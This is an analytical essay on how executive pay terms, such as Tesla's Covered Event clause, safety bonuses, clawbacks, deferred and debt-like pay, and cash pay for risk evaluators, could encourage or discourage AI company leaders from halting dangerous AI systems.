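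## Pay terms that excuse a halt

A pay contract can settle in advance what happens to an executive's award if her company stops an AI system. An adjustment clause changes or waives a target when a stated event occurs. For example, a retailer might exclude from its sales target any month when a hurricane closed its shops. Tesla's award has an adjustment clause, so the argument's fourth premise is not entirely true of it. However, the clause seems to protect Musk only when someone else makes Tesla stop.

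### The Covered Event clause

Section III.C of Tesla's award agreement lets Musk earn tranches without meeting enough operational milestones if there is a "Covered Event", meaning any event outside Tesla's control that has "a substantial adverse impact" on its ability to reach the target for FSD subscriptions, robots or robotaxis. An event that affects only the target of 20 million vehicles does not count.

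Laws, regulations and other "governmental action or inaction" can qualify if they prohibit or restrict the design, sale, manufacture or operation of these products. Wars, pandemics and natural disasters can also qualify if they impair Tesla's operations. These are only examples, so other outside events could count too. Because "inaction" counts, Musk might get relief if a regulator spent years considering a car without a steering wheel, even if it never refused permission.

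Musk can use the clause only after September 3, 2028, three years after the grant, although the event can happen earlier. Tesla's average market value must also meet the tranche's milestone over the previous year, in addition to the usual six-month and thirty-day periods. The clause therefore excuses operational milestones but not market-value milestones.

Tesla does not have to show that it would otherwise have reached the product target. The clause also does not exclude events that Tesla helped to cause. If faulty software led to several deaths and a regulator banned the whole robotaxi fleet, the ban would still count as government action. The directors could decide that a ban Tesla had provoked was not outside its control, but the clause does not require them to.

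The clause also leaves open how many missed milestones a Covered Event excuses. On a narrow reading, the directors would treat only the affected product target as met. On a broad reading, Musk would need no operational milestones, not even the profit targets, for any tranche whose market-value condition Tesla had met. Suppose a government bans the robots after Tesla has met the vehicle and subscription targets and has been worth $5.0 trillion for a year. Musk would get three tranches on the narrow reading and seven on the broad one. The four extra tranches would be worth about $131 billion after the offset.

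The main sentence fits the broad reading, because it makes tranches available "despite not meeting the required number of Operational Milestones". The heading, "Deemed Achievement of New Product Goals", fits the narrow one, but another term bars anyone from using headings to interpret the agreement. A later sentence, under which one event may affect several product goals, also fits the narrow reading, because the number of goals affected would hardly matter if harm to a single goal removed every requirement. Tesla's disinterested directors would have to decide in good faith, and a dispute would go to a court in Texas.

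Meridian Compensation Partners left the clause out of its summary of the award's main terms, although the clause could be worth more to Musk than several of the milestones.

### Three ways to stop

Suppose that in 2033 Tesla has been worth $3.2 trillion for a year and has met the vehicle and subscription targets. Musk has earned two tranches and needs one more operational milestone to earn the third, which would be worth about $17 billion.

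If a regulator bans robotaxis, the clause clearly applies. The ban might cut Tesla's value by 30%, to $2.2 trillion, but its thirty-day average value would stay above the $3.0 trillion milestone for about four trading days. If the directors tested the conditions on one of those days, Musk could apparently earn the third tranche without another operational milestone. That tranche would be worth about $8 billion at the lower share price.

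If Musk instead suspends the robots because he thinks they are dangerous, he appears to get no relief, because the decision was Tesla's own. He would have to reach another operational milestone by September 2035 or lose the tranche. His lawyers could argue that the discovery of the danger was the outside event. That argument would be hard to defend if the fault lay in Tesla's design, but easier if, for example, criminals had found a way to hijack any humanoid robot.

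The result is least certain if Tesla suspends the robots after a regulator threatens to order a suspension. A letter giving Tesla a week to comply is a kind of government action, and the clause mentions enforcement policies. But the regulator has not yet prohibited anything, and Tesla could have waited for the order. Musk would have a better case if the threat were in writing. OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 at the government's request would raise the same difficulty under a clause like this one.

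So an ordered halt could leave Musk about $8 billion better off than a voluntary one that had the same effect on Tesla's share price. That helps by giving him less reason to fight an order, but it also gives him a reason to wait for one. A dangerous product might then stay on sale for months while a regulator gathered evidence. If the robots weren't selling, he might even welcome a ban, because it would excuse a target he was going to miss.

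The $8 billion is small beside his other losses. If Tesla's market value fell 30% from $3.2 trillion, he would lose about $176 billion on the Tesla shares he owns apart from the award, whoever ordered the halt. The clause could affect whether he acts now or waits for the regulator, but a halt would still be expensive for him.

### What boards usually excuse

Tesla's distinction between outside events and its own choices is common. Carter, Lynch and Peng, in *Covid-19 Motivated Changes to Executive Compensation*, describe a "controllability principle", under which boards put less weight on results that a chief executive controls less. This makes sense if the aim is to reward skill. But a leader who halts voluntarily controls that decision, so a board that follows the principle will excuse her only if she waits until she has no choice.

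Compensation Advisory Partners (2021) looked at about 100 American companies whose financial years ended around September 2020 and found that 42% had changed their incentive plans because of the pandemic. Darden Restaurants left out its sales from March to May 2020 when it calculated bonuses, according to International Business Times' *CEOs Weather Pandemic With Compensation Largely Intact*.

*How the COVID-19 Pandemic Influenced Incentive Plans*, by Kesner, Bright and Pappas, found that most companies in a similar group did not adjust payouts. Those that adjusted annual bonuses usually kept the payouts below target, and shareholders generally thought this reasonable. Shareholders and proxy advisers were much less tolerant of changes to multi-year share awards. Most of the pay that could discourage an AI halt comes from these awards, so a board that waited until after a halt to change the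 targets would probably meet resistance. It would do better to write the exemption into the award at the start.

The board of Philips, the Dutch medical technology company, treated an outside problem and a safety decision differently when it set executive pay for 2021. That year the company began a voluntary recall of breathing machines and also lost sales because it could not get enough electronic parts. According to Philips' *Report of the Remuneration Committee 2021*, the board excused half of the €498 million in sales lost to the shortages but made no adjustment for the recall. The chief executive, Frans van Houten, received 64% of his target bonus.

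Many shareholders thought even that was too generous. Almost 80% of those at the 2022 meeting opposed the executives' bonuses, partly because of the recall, according to Dutch News' *Philips shareholders vote overwhelmingly to reject bonus for CEO* (2022). Their anger is understandable, since Philips had sold the machines. But an executive who expects to lose her bonus for recalling a product has a reason to delay the recall. An AI company's board would need to separate the cost of a fault from the cost of acting on it, which Philips' board did not do.

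Boards have been more willing to shield executives' pay from the cost of lawsuits. The drug distributor AmerisourceBergen took a $6.6 billion charge in its 2020 financial year for a proposed opioid settlement. It excluded the charge when calculating executives' pay, which turned a $3.4 billion loss into a $1.6 billion "adjusted" profit, according to a Washington Post article quoted by the shareholder group As You Sow. The chief executive received a 26% raise and a $2.5 million cash bonus, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reports. Shareholders approved his pay, although ISS and Glass Lewis opposed it.

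Two rival distributors did the opposite after pressure from investors. McKesson cut its chief executive's pay by $2.9 million because of its opioid costs, though he still made $14.8 million, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Cardinal Health reduced the bonuses of its five highest-paid executives (Hammerand, 2021, *Cardinal Health docks executive bonuses over opioid costs*).

If an AI company treated recalls as Philips did and lawsuits as AmerisourceBergen did, its executives would lose pay for withdrawing a dangerous system but keep their pay if they left it running and the victims sued. That would be the worst combination for safety. Musk's profit targets avoid the second problem, because Tesla's adjusted EBITDA counts legal settlements. But it excludes impairment, so writing off an idle robot factory after a halt would not count against him.

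### Do adjustments usually raise pay?

Companies adjust profits up more often than down. In 2023 the average adjusted profit was 29% above profit under standard accounting rules, according to Financial Planning's *S&P 500 companies boost profit by stripping more items from earnings*. That does not prove that executives are overpaid, because some of the excluded costs are unusual. Boards also sometimes exclude costs they want executives to take on, such as research, so that the spending doesn't reduce bonuses. An exemption for safety halts would follow the same reasoning.

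But in *Why Do Large Positive Non-GAAP Earnings Adjustments Predict Abnormally High CEO Pay?*, Guest, Kothari and Pozen (2023) found that S&P 500 companies making large upward adjustments paid their chief executives 5% to 20% more than expected, or about $600,000 to $2.4 million. These companies also had worse results and share returns than others. Guest and colleagues think some executives use the adjustments to make high pay look deserved. They found no excess pay at companies with small adjustments and attribute most chief executives' pay to skill and performance.

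The evidence from the pandemic is more mixed. The law firm Cooley describes a study of 92 companies that acted on annual bonuses in 2020. Of these, 44 reduced the payments and 31 changed the terms in the chief executive's favour, usually by lowering targets. Carter and colleagues found that well-timed share grants partly offset the pay that chief executives gave up, and that the later rise in those shares was worth more than the salary cuts.

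Investors therefore have good reason to distrust any new exemption, including one for safety. An executive could use it to protect a bonus she had not earned, and shareholders would find that hard to detect.

### A clause for safety halts

No AI developer seems to have public pay terms that excuse a voluntary safety halt, and no proposal for such terms seems to be well known. A private contract could contain them without outsiders knowing. In describing the 58 companies that included AI in executives' incentives, Haggerty mentions goals for adopting AI and managing its risks, but no target that a board would waive if an executive stopped using AI.

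Boards may soon have more chances to write pay terms that excuse a halt. Meridian Compensation Partners thinks the race to build the best AI model may make very large awards necessary at leading technology companies. Tesla could also add such a term to Musk's existing award, since he would have little reason to refuse to sign a change in his favour.

The clause should take effect after a written finding that a system is too dangerous to keep training, deploying or selling, whether or not a government has intervened. If the clause were more generous after a government order, executives would again have a reason to wait for one. The finding could refer to dangers the company had described in advance, such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon. No list will cover every danger, so the clause would also need a general category for serious harm to the public.

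The executive should not be the one to certify that her halt qualifies under the pay terms. Directors with no interest in her award might also be biased, because they might own shares that a halt would hurt or owe their seats to her votes. Outside technical experts could judge whether the danger was credible, leaving the directors to apply the pay terms. They should consider only what she could have known at the time, because a halt that later proves unnecessary may still have been sensible. They also need to decide quickly, because an executive who must wait a year for a decision will probably assume she has lost a fortune.

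Market-value targets are the hardest to adjust. If the clause waived only product targets, the executive could still lose her award because the share price fell. If it also waived market-value targets, she could collect an award for growth while shareholders lost money. A compromise is to extend the deadline for every target by the length of the halt.

In the earlier model, a halt eliminated the leader's 50% chance of a $20 billion award. Suppose that stopping the award's clock during a halt leaves her a 40% chance. The table shows the expected pay she would still lose by halting, which her concern for others, worth $8 billion, would have to make up for.

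| Terms after a halt | Chance of the award | Gap with a 1% stake | Gap with a 10% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exemption | 0% | $12 billion | $34.5 billion |
| Clock stops | 40% | $4 billion | $26.5 billion |
| Award paid in full | 100% | none: she gains $8 billion | $14.5 billion |

If the award's clock stops during a halt, the smaller owner chooses to halt instead of carrying on. Paying the award in full goes too far, because she would make $8 billion by halting, so she would do it for the money even if she cared about nobody else. The larger owner carries on under all three sets of terms, so an exemption would do more to persuade hired executives, like those who received Meta's options, than to persuade founders.

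The relief also needs a time limit, or an executive could keep an award open for decades. A board might stop the clock for up to two years and require a new certificate every six months. If all the relief ended on one day, the executive would have a strong reason to restart the system just before that day. Letting the clock run at half speed for a third year would make the end of the relief less abrupt.

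The clause must also stop an executive from calling a product dangerous when it has merely failed to sell. Her sales before the halt are a useful check. Suppose she must deliver a million robots by 2035 and permanently withdraws them two years before the deadline, after delivering 400,000. If she had been delivering 350,000 a year, she was on course for 1.1 million, and the board could fairly treat the target as met. At 250,000 a year, she would have reached only 900,000, so she should get no credit. This test would work badly for a model with no sales yet, so the directors might have to rely on an independent forecast of demand.

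Publishing the reasons for any relief would help shareholders spot abuse. In the opioid case, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that BlackRock wanted a "robust explanation" of why the board had not reduced the chief executive's payout. A 2022 shareholder proposal in AmerisourceBergen's proxy statement would have let the board exclude legal costs from pay targets only if it disclosed and justified the decision. An AI company could likewise disclose and justify relief for safety halts, while withholding technical details that might help an attacker. It should also withdraw the relief if the executive restarts the project at another company she owns.

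A generous exemption could still make an executive careless, because she could release a risky system knowing that she would keep her award if she later had to withdraw the system. The clause should therefore protect her only from losing pay because of a halt. If she ignored warnings before the release, the board should be able to cut her pay for that, even if it excuses every target she missed during the halt.

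## Pay terms that reward safety or punish harm

An exemption protects an executive who halts an AI system, but it doesn't give her a reason to look for danger or penalize her for ignoring it. Companies in other industries have tried to create these incentives, usually by tying bonuses to safety goals. Bank regulators have gone further by keeping pay at risk for years. Some of these designs would reward an AI executive for halting a system, while others would only reward her for a year with no recorded accidents.

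### Safety goals in bonuses

Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 people. A quarter of its executives' bonuses that year depended on safety. In 2011 the company told shareholders that 2010 had been the "best year in safety performance in our company's history", and it paid the executives safety bonuses. After a public outcry, they gave the money to a victims' fund.

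Transocean may well have been right by its own measure. It mainly counted recordable incidents per 200,000 hours of work, which treats a death the same as a cut that needs stitches. Suppose a company has 20,000 workers who each work 2,000 hours a year, and it records 160 incidents that year, for a rate of 0.8. An explosion that killed 11 people and injured 17 would raise the rate to 0.94, and the company could cancel out the rise by preventing 28 minor injuries elsewhere. Transocean also used a second measure that accounted for severity, but the executives still earned a safety bonus.

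On the day of the explosion, managers from Transocean and BP were visiting the rig, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day of work. That record was a poor indicator of the risk of a blowout.

An AI company could make the same mistake by paying executives bonuses for having few reported incidents. An executive would get the same bonus whether she withdrew a dangerous model or left it running and nothing went wrong. If the withdrawal counted as an incident, it would reduce her bonus. She might also prefer not to hear about problems. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2012 that little research existed on safety bonuses, but that several experts linked bonuses for low injury rates to workers not reporting injuries.

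Boeing's version is better. After a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, Boeing based 60% of that year's bonus in its commercial aircraft division on safety and quality, whereas 75% had previously depended on financial results. A manager who stopped the production line to fix a fault might now gain more of her bonus for quality than she lost for cash flow. It is hard to tell whether the change worked, because American regulators capped 737 MAX production in the same year, which removed much of the temptation to hurry. Boeing's top executives also get most of their pay in shares, so a long stoppage would cost them much more through their shares than through their bonuses.

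Microsoft began linking pay to security in 2024, a year after Chinese hackers broke into US officials' email accounts. Nadella asked the board to reduce his cash bonus for the year to June 2024, and it cut the bonus from $10.7 million to $5.2 million. His total pay still rose 63%, to $79.1 million, because of his stock awards.

Security then became a separate category in the bonus plan. According to Microsoft's *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025), it made up 10% of Nadella's cash bonus for the year to June 2025, and the board scored him 140 out of 200. That earned him $1.05 million, about 1% of his pay for the year. The products and customers category had the same weight, and he scored 160 in it. Achievements in that category included two gigawatts of new data-centre capacity and 100 million monthly users of Microsoft's Copilot apps.

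If Nadella suspended an AI service because it was insecure, and the board raised his security score from 140 to the maximum, he would gain $450,000. But growth in Azure, the cloud business through which Microsoft sells much of its AI, determines 35% of a stock award with a target value of $50 million. If the suspension cut the payout on that part by 3%, he would lose more than he gained.

The board could still reward caution, because it judges security partly on culture and on reducing risks. For example, it could have counted the delay of Recall, a feature that took frequent screenshots of users' activity. Microsoft postponed the launch in June 2024 after security researchers objected, and released the feature the following April. But the security achievements the board listed for Nadella that year include engineering work, a programme for European governments and help for rural hospitals,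 but no product that Microsoft delayed or withdrew.

### What a safety score leaves out

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) explained the general problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. An employee divides her effort between two tasks, and her employer can measure only one of them. The more the employer pays for the measured task, the more effort she takes away from the other. If she does not mind risk, the best bonus for each unit of measured work is

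*b* = *B*₁ − *k* × *B*₂

Here *B*₁ is the value to the employer of one more unit of measured work, *B*₂ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured work, and *k* is how much unmeasured work each extra unit of measured work displaces.

Suppose an hour spent preventing minor injuries is worth $100 to a drilling company, and an hour spent checking for a possible blowout is worth $300. If each extra hour on injuries takes 15 minutes away from the checks, the company should pay a bonus of $25 an hour for preventing injuries. If it takes away 20 minutes or more, the company should pay no bonus at all, even though preventing injuries is worthwhile.

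A decision to halt is extremely hard to measure because, if an executive gets it right, nobody sees the disaster she prevented. A board can count completed safety tests and repaired faults, but a high bonus for those could draw attention away from whether the company should release the model at all.

The model also gives boards a reason not to reward growth heavily, since robots delivered and cloud revenue are easy to measure too. A board that already pays heavily for them cannot offset that incentive with a 10% weight on safety. It would have to pay less for growth or find a much better measure of safety.

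*The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation* (Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita, 2022) makes related objections to tying pay to environmental, social and governance (ESG) goals. Slightly more than half of the companies in the S&P 100 had put such goals in their chief executives' pay. Bebchuk and Tallarita found that the goals usually covered a few narrow aspects of the welfare of employees, customers or the public, so executives might neglect the rest. Outsiders could seldom check whether an executive had met the goals, which made it easy for a friendly board to pay her more.

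Some evidence supports such pay terms. Caroline Flammer, Bryan Hong and Dylan Minor (2019) studied S&P 500 companies between 2004 and 2013 and found that companies reduced their emissions and placed more value on long-term results after tying executive pay to social and environmental criteria. Companies already planning to improve may have been more likely to adopt the criteria, although the researchers tried to account for this. Defenders of these terms can also point out that without a safety goal, all of an executive's performance pay rewards something else.

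That defence is reasonable for emissions, which a company can measure every year, but weaker for halts. A board might do better to tie pay to preparations it can test, such as how quickly the company can withdraw a model in a rehearsal and move its customers to an older one. This would make stopping easier, though it would not reward it directly.

### Taking pay back

Malus means cancelling pay that an executive has not yet received, and clawback means recovering pay already received. Under a rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2022, companies listed on American stock exchanges must have a clawback policy. If a company corrects its accounts, it must recover any excess incentive pay its executives received over the previous three financial years, even if they did nothing wrong. The rule covers pay that depended on financial results or the share price.

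Under this rule, executives could keep all their pay even if their company's model helped someone kill a thousand people, as long as the company's accounts were correct. Microsoft's own policy covers misconduct as well as restatements, but releasing a risky model after an honest misjudgement is not necessarily misconduct.

Some companies take back executive pay for reasons other than accounting problems. Wells Fargo's board took back $69 million from its former chief executive, John Stumpf, including about $41 million in unvested stock, after employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. Boeing's policy lets the board recover pay from an executive who broke a rule, or negligently supervised someone who did, if this compromised the safety of a product and could seriously harm the company, its customers or the public. Boeing widened the policy after two 737 MAX crashes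 killed 346 people. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive at the time of the crashes, left with about $62 million in stock and pension benefits.

A similar trigger for AI could discourage a halt if it were badly designed. Suppose an executive with $20 million of unvested shares finds a fault that she should have caught before the release. If she halts, everyone will learn about the fault, and she thinks there is a 50% chance that the board will cancel her shares. If she keeps quiet, she thinks the chance is 10%. She would therefore expect to lose $10 million on average if she halts and $2 million if she keeps quiet.

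The board could avoid this by punishing failure to act on a known danger instead of the fault itself. An executive would lose her shares if she saw the evidence and carried on, but not if she reported the fault and halted promptly. The board would need records of who received which test results and when, and directors with no stake of their own to judge her conduct. It would also need enough unvested pay to cancel, since recovering money already spent can take years in court. The penalty should apply whether or not a disaster follows. Otherwise, an executive who gambled recklessly and got lucky would lose nothing.

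Even a well-written trigger may only push executives toward harmful behavior it doesn't cover. Chan, Chen, Chen and Yu (2015) studied American companies that had voluntarily adopted clawback policies. Manipulating accounting estimates can lead to a restatement, and executives at these companies did it less, but they made profits look better by other means, such as cutting research spending. An AI executive might similarly avoid receiving a test result in writing.

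### Making executives wait

Malus works only while a company still owes an executive pay, so regulators have made bankers wait for part of their bonuses. European Union rules require banks to defer at least 40% of the bonuses of staff who take significant risks, and 60% of the largest bonuses, for four to five years. The United Kingdom was stricter with senior managers until October 2025, when it cut their minimum wait by about half, to four years. British banks must be able to cut bonuses after a serious failure of risk management, whether or not the accounts were wrong. This requirement is much closer to what an AI company would need than the American rule is.

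Anya Kleymenova and Irem Tuna (2021) found that after the UK introduced its pay code, British banks reduced their risk-taking relative to similar firms that the code did not cover. More of the banks' chief executives also left. Florian Hoffmann, Roman Inderst and Marcus Opp (2022) showed in a theoretical model that requiring a moderate delay in pay can improve risk management, but requiring a very long one makes it worse. Managers value pay less if they have to wait for it, so rewarding care becomes more expensive and the bank encourages less of it.

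Whether deferring an executive's pay makes a halt more likely depends on the form of the pay. If she is owed shares, a halt that lowers the share price for several years will still hurt her, and the deferral prevents her from selling beforehand. If she is owed a fixed sum of cash that the board can cancel after a safety failure, she keeps the full amount if she halts and could lose it all in a disaster. Musk's Tesla award is in shares, so its long vesting period does not protect him from a fall in the share price after a halt. European bank rules require at least half of a bonus to be in shares or similar instruments, so an AI company that copied them exactly would get the less useful kind of deferral.

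### Pay that behaves like debt

A company bond pays a fixed amount unless the company fails. Alex Edmans and Qi Liu (2011) argued in *Inside Debt* that companies should pay executives partly in this form. A salary or reputation already gives an executive a reason to avoid bankruptcy, but a bond also gives her a reason to care how much would be left for creditors afterwards. Ordinary pensions and deferred pay often work this way, because she may be one of those creditors if her company collapses.

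Debt-like pay is unusually well suited to keeping executives willing to halt a product, because a halt can greatly reduce the share price without affecting the company's ability to pay what it owes. Suppose a halt would reduce a company's value by 30%, a disaster would make the company worthless, and an executive has $100 million of pay at stake.

| Form of pay | Loss if she halts | Loss in a disaster | When a selfish executive would halt |
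|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | $30 million | $100 million | chance of disaster above 30% |
| Half shares, half bonds | $15 million | $100 million | chance of disaster above 15% |
| Bonds, or cash that a disaster would cancel | none | $100 million | at any chance of disaster |
| Cash she already has | none | none | no financial reason either way |

Pensions and deferred compensation are debts the company owes its executives. With this kind of pay, no director has to decide whether a halt was justified, and the executive has no incident count to manipulate. Rangarajan Sundaram and David Yermack (2007) studied 237 large American companies and found a lower risk of default where chief executives had more of their pay in this form. Rosalind Bennett, Levent Güntay and Haluk Unal (2015) found that banks whose chiefs held more of this debt in 2006 fared better in the financial crisis. Neither result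 proves that the debt made executives careful, because cautious people may choose employers with good pensions.

Credit Suisse paid some bonuses as awards that behaved like risky bonds. The threat of losing them did not prevent the bank's collapse in March 2023, when staff lost about $400 million of these awards. Many went to court to get the money back.

Paying executives in company bonds could also backfire at an AI company that is short of cash. If halting its best model for a year would leave the company unable to pay for its data centres, the halt could make an executive's bonds worthless. She would then have as much reason as any shareholder to keep selling the model. Like shares, the bonds would not make her consider harm beyond what the company could pay for.

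For a bond to work, executives would also need to hold few shares. A $1 billion bond would have little effect on a founder with $100 billion of stock. In the earlier model, concern for others must fill a $25 billion gap, and the bond would reduce that gap by only $50 million.

### Cash for risk evaluators

Another option, suggested by Holmström and Milgrom's model, is to give the hard-to-measure task to someone else and pay that person a flat salary. A 2024 forum post proposed something similar for AI companies. Almost everyone at these companies gets much of their pay in equity, including the people who assess whether a new model is safe to release. Those assessors could lose a great deal of money by warning that a model is unsafe. Paying them in cash would remove that conflict of interest.

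The main objection to paying evaluators in cash instead of equity is that an alarm is more convincing from someone who loses money by raising it. Colleagues may also trust an evaluator more if she has the same stake in the company as they do, and may dismiss her as an outsider if she is paid on different terms. Someone replied in the same discussion that a company's response to a risk estimate should not depend on how loyal the evaluator seems. That is true, but companies do not always work as they should. The person who raised the objection still favoured cash on balance, which seems right, because the equity that would make an evaluator's alarm more credible also makes her less likely to raise it.

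Cost is a smaller problem. One participant put a mid-level researcher's pay at $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. At that rate, replacing the equity of 1,000 researchers would cost about $600 million a year, but replacing that of 50 evaluators would cost about $30 million. Deciding who counts as an evaluator would be harder. If the term includes the executives who make the final decision, the proposal becomes much more radical. Another suggestion was to pay evaluators nothing until events proved them right and then give them a huge prize. This would exclude people who need a salary, and a successful halt might leave no proof that the evaluators were right.

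Paying an evaluator in cash would not reward her for recommending a halt, but she would not lose money if her recommendation lowered the share price. For this to work, she could not keep any shares from earlier years, and she might still fear for her job. The larger limitation is that she usually cannot order the halt herself, so an honest warning may change nothing if the chief executive has billions in shares and is free to ignore her.

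### AI safety in current pay plans

The known terms of the main executive awards at Anthropic, SpaceX, Alphabet and Meta include no AI safety condition. *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Dario and Daniela Amodei each received about 2.9 million stock units in 2026, which vest over several years after the listing if they stay. At the November 23 share price, each grant is worth about $257 million. A halt could reduce the value of the units but not their number, and a leader whom the directors dismissed for refusing to halt would lose any unvested units. Anthropic relies on its governance rather than pay terms for safety, particularly on the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

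Microsoft's security bonus comes closest to rewarding AI safety. The two goals overlap because an insecure AI system can be dangerous, but a model that is fully secure against hackers can still give its own users instructions for a weapon. When Microsoft explains executives' scores, it also credits Nadella, under the heading of culture, with leadership on AI policy, including "the promotion of responsible AI innovation and diffusion". Diffusion means getting more people to use AI, so the phrase covers both caution and growth, and it has no target or weight of its own.

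### What shareholders have asked for

No proposal to tie executive pay to AI safety seems to have reached a shareholder vote at any of these companies, although Anthropic and SpaceX listed too recently to have had much opportunity. Most shareholder proposals about AI between 2022 and 2025 concerned social matters such as child safety, misinformation and jobs, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* (2025).

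Shareholder support for AI proposals in general is low and falling. Average support at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta was 21.4% in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). The most popular proposal in 2026, with 18.4%, asked Amazon how AI and data centres would affect its climate targets. A proposal to make the audit committee of Alphabet's board responsible for overseeing AI got 3.7%.

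Founders' votes make some of these proposals look less popular with other shareholders than they were. A proposal on the risks of using other people's data to train AI won 10.2% of the vote at Meta and 12.3% at Alphabet. Assuming every share was voted and the founders cast all their votes against it, about 26% of the other votes at each company were in favour. At Microsoft, which has no controlling founder, a proposal for a report on whether customers misuse its AI and cloud services to violate human rights also won just over 26% in 2025. That proposal is on the ballot again for December 8, 2026, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026).

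A pay proposal would probably do worse, because it would ask the board to change executives' contracts instead of publishing a report. Tesla's shareholders overwhelmingly rejected even a study of sustainability goals in pay. Alliance Advisors' *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (2026) records proposals from conservative shareholders in 2024, 2025 and 2026 to remove ESG goals from executive pay. These shareholders might see an AI safety goal as another ESG goal, unless its supporters could show that it protected the company's value as well as the public.
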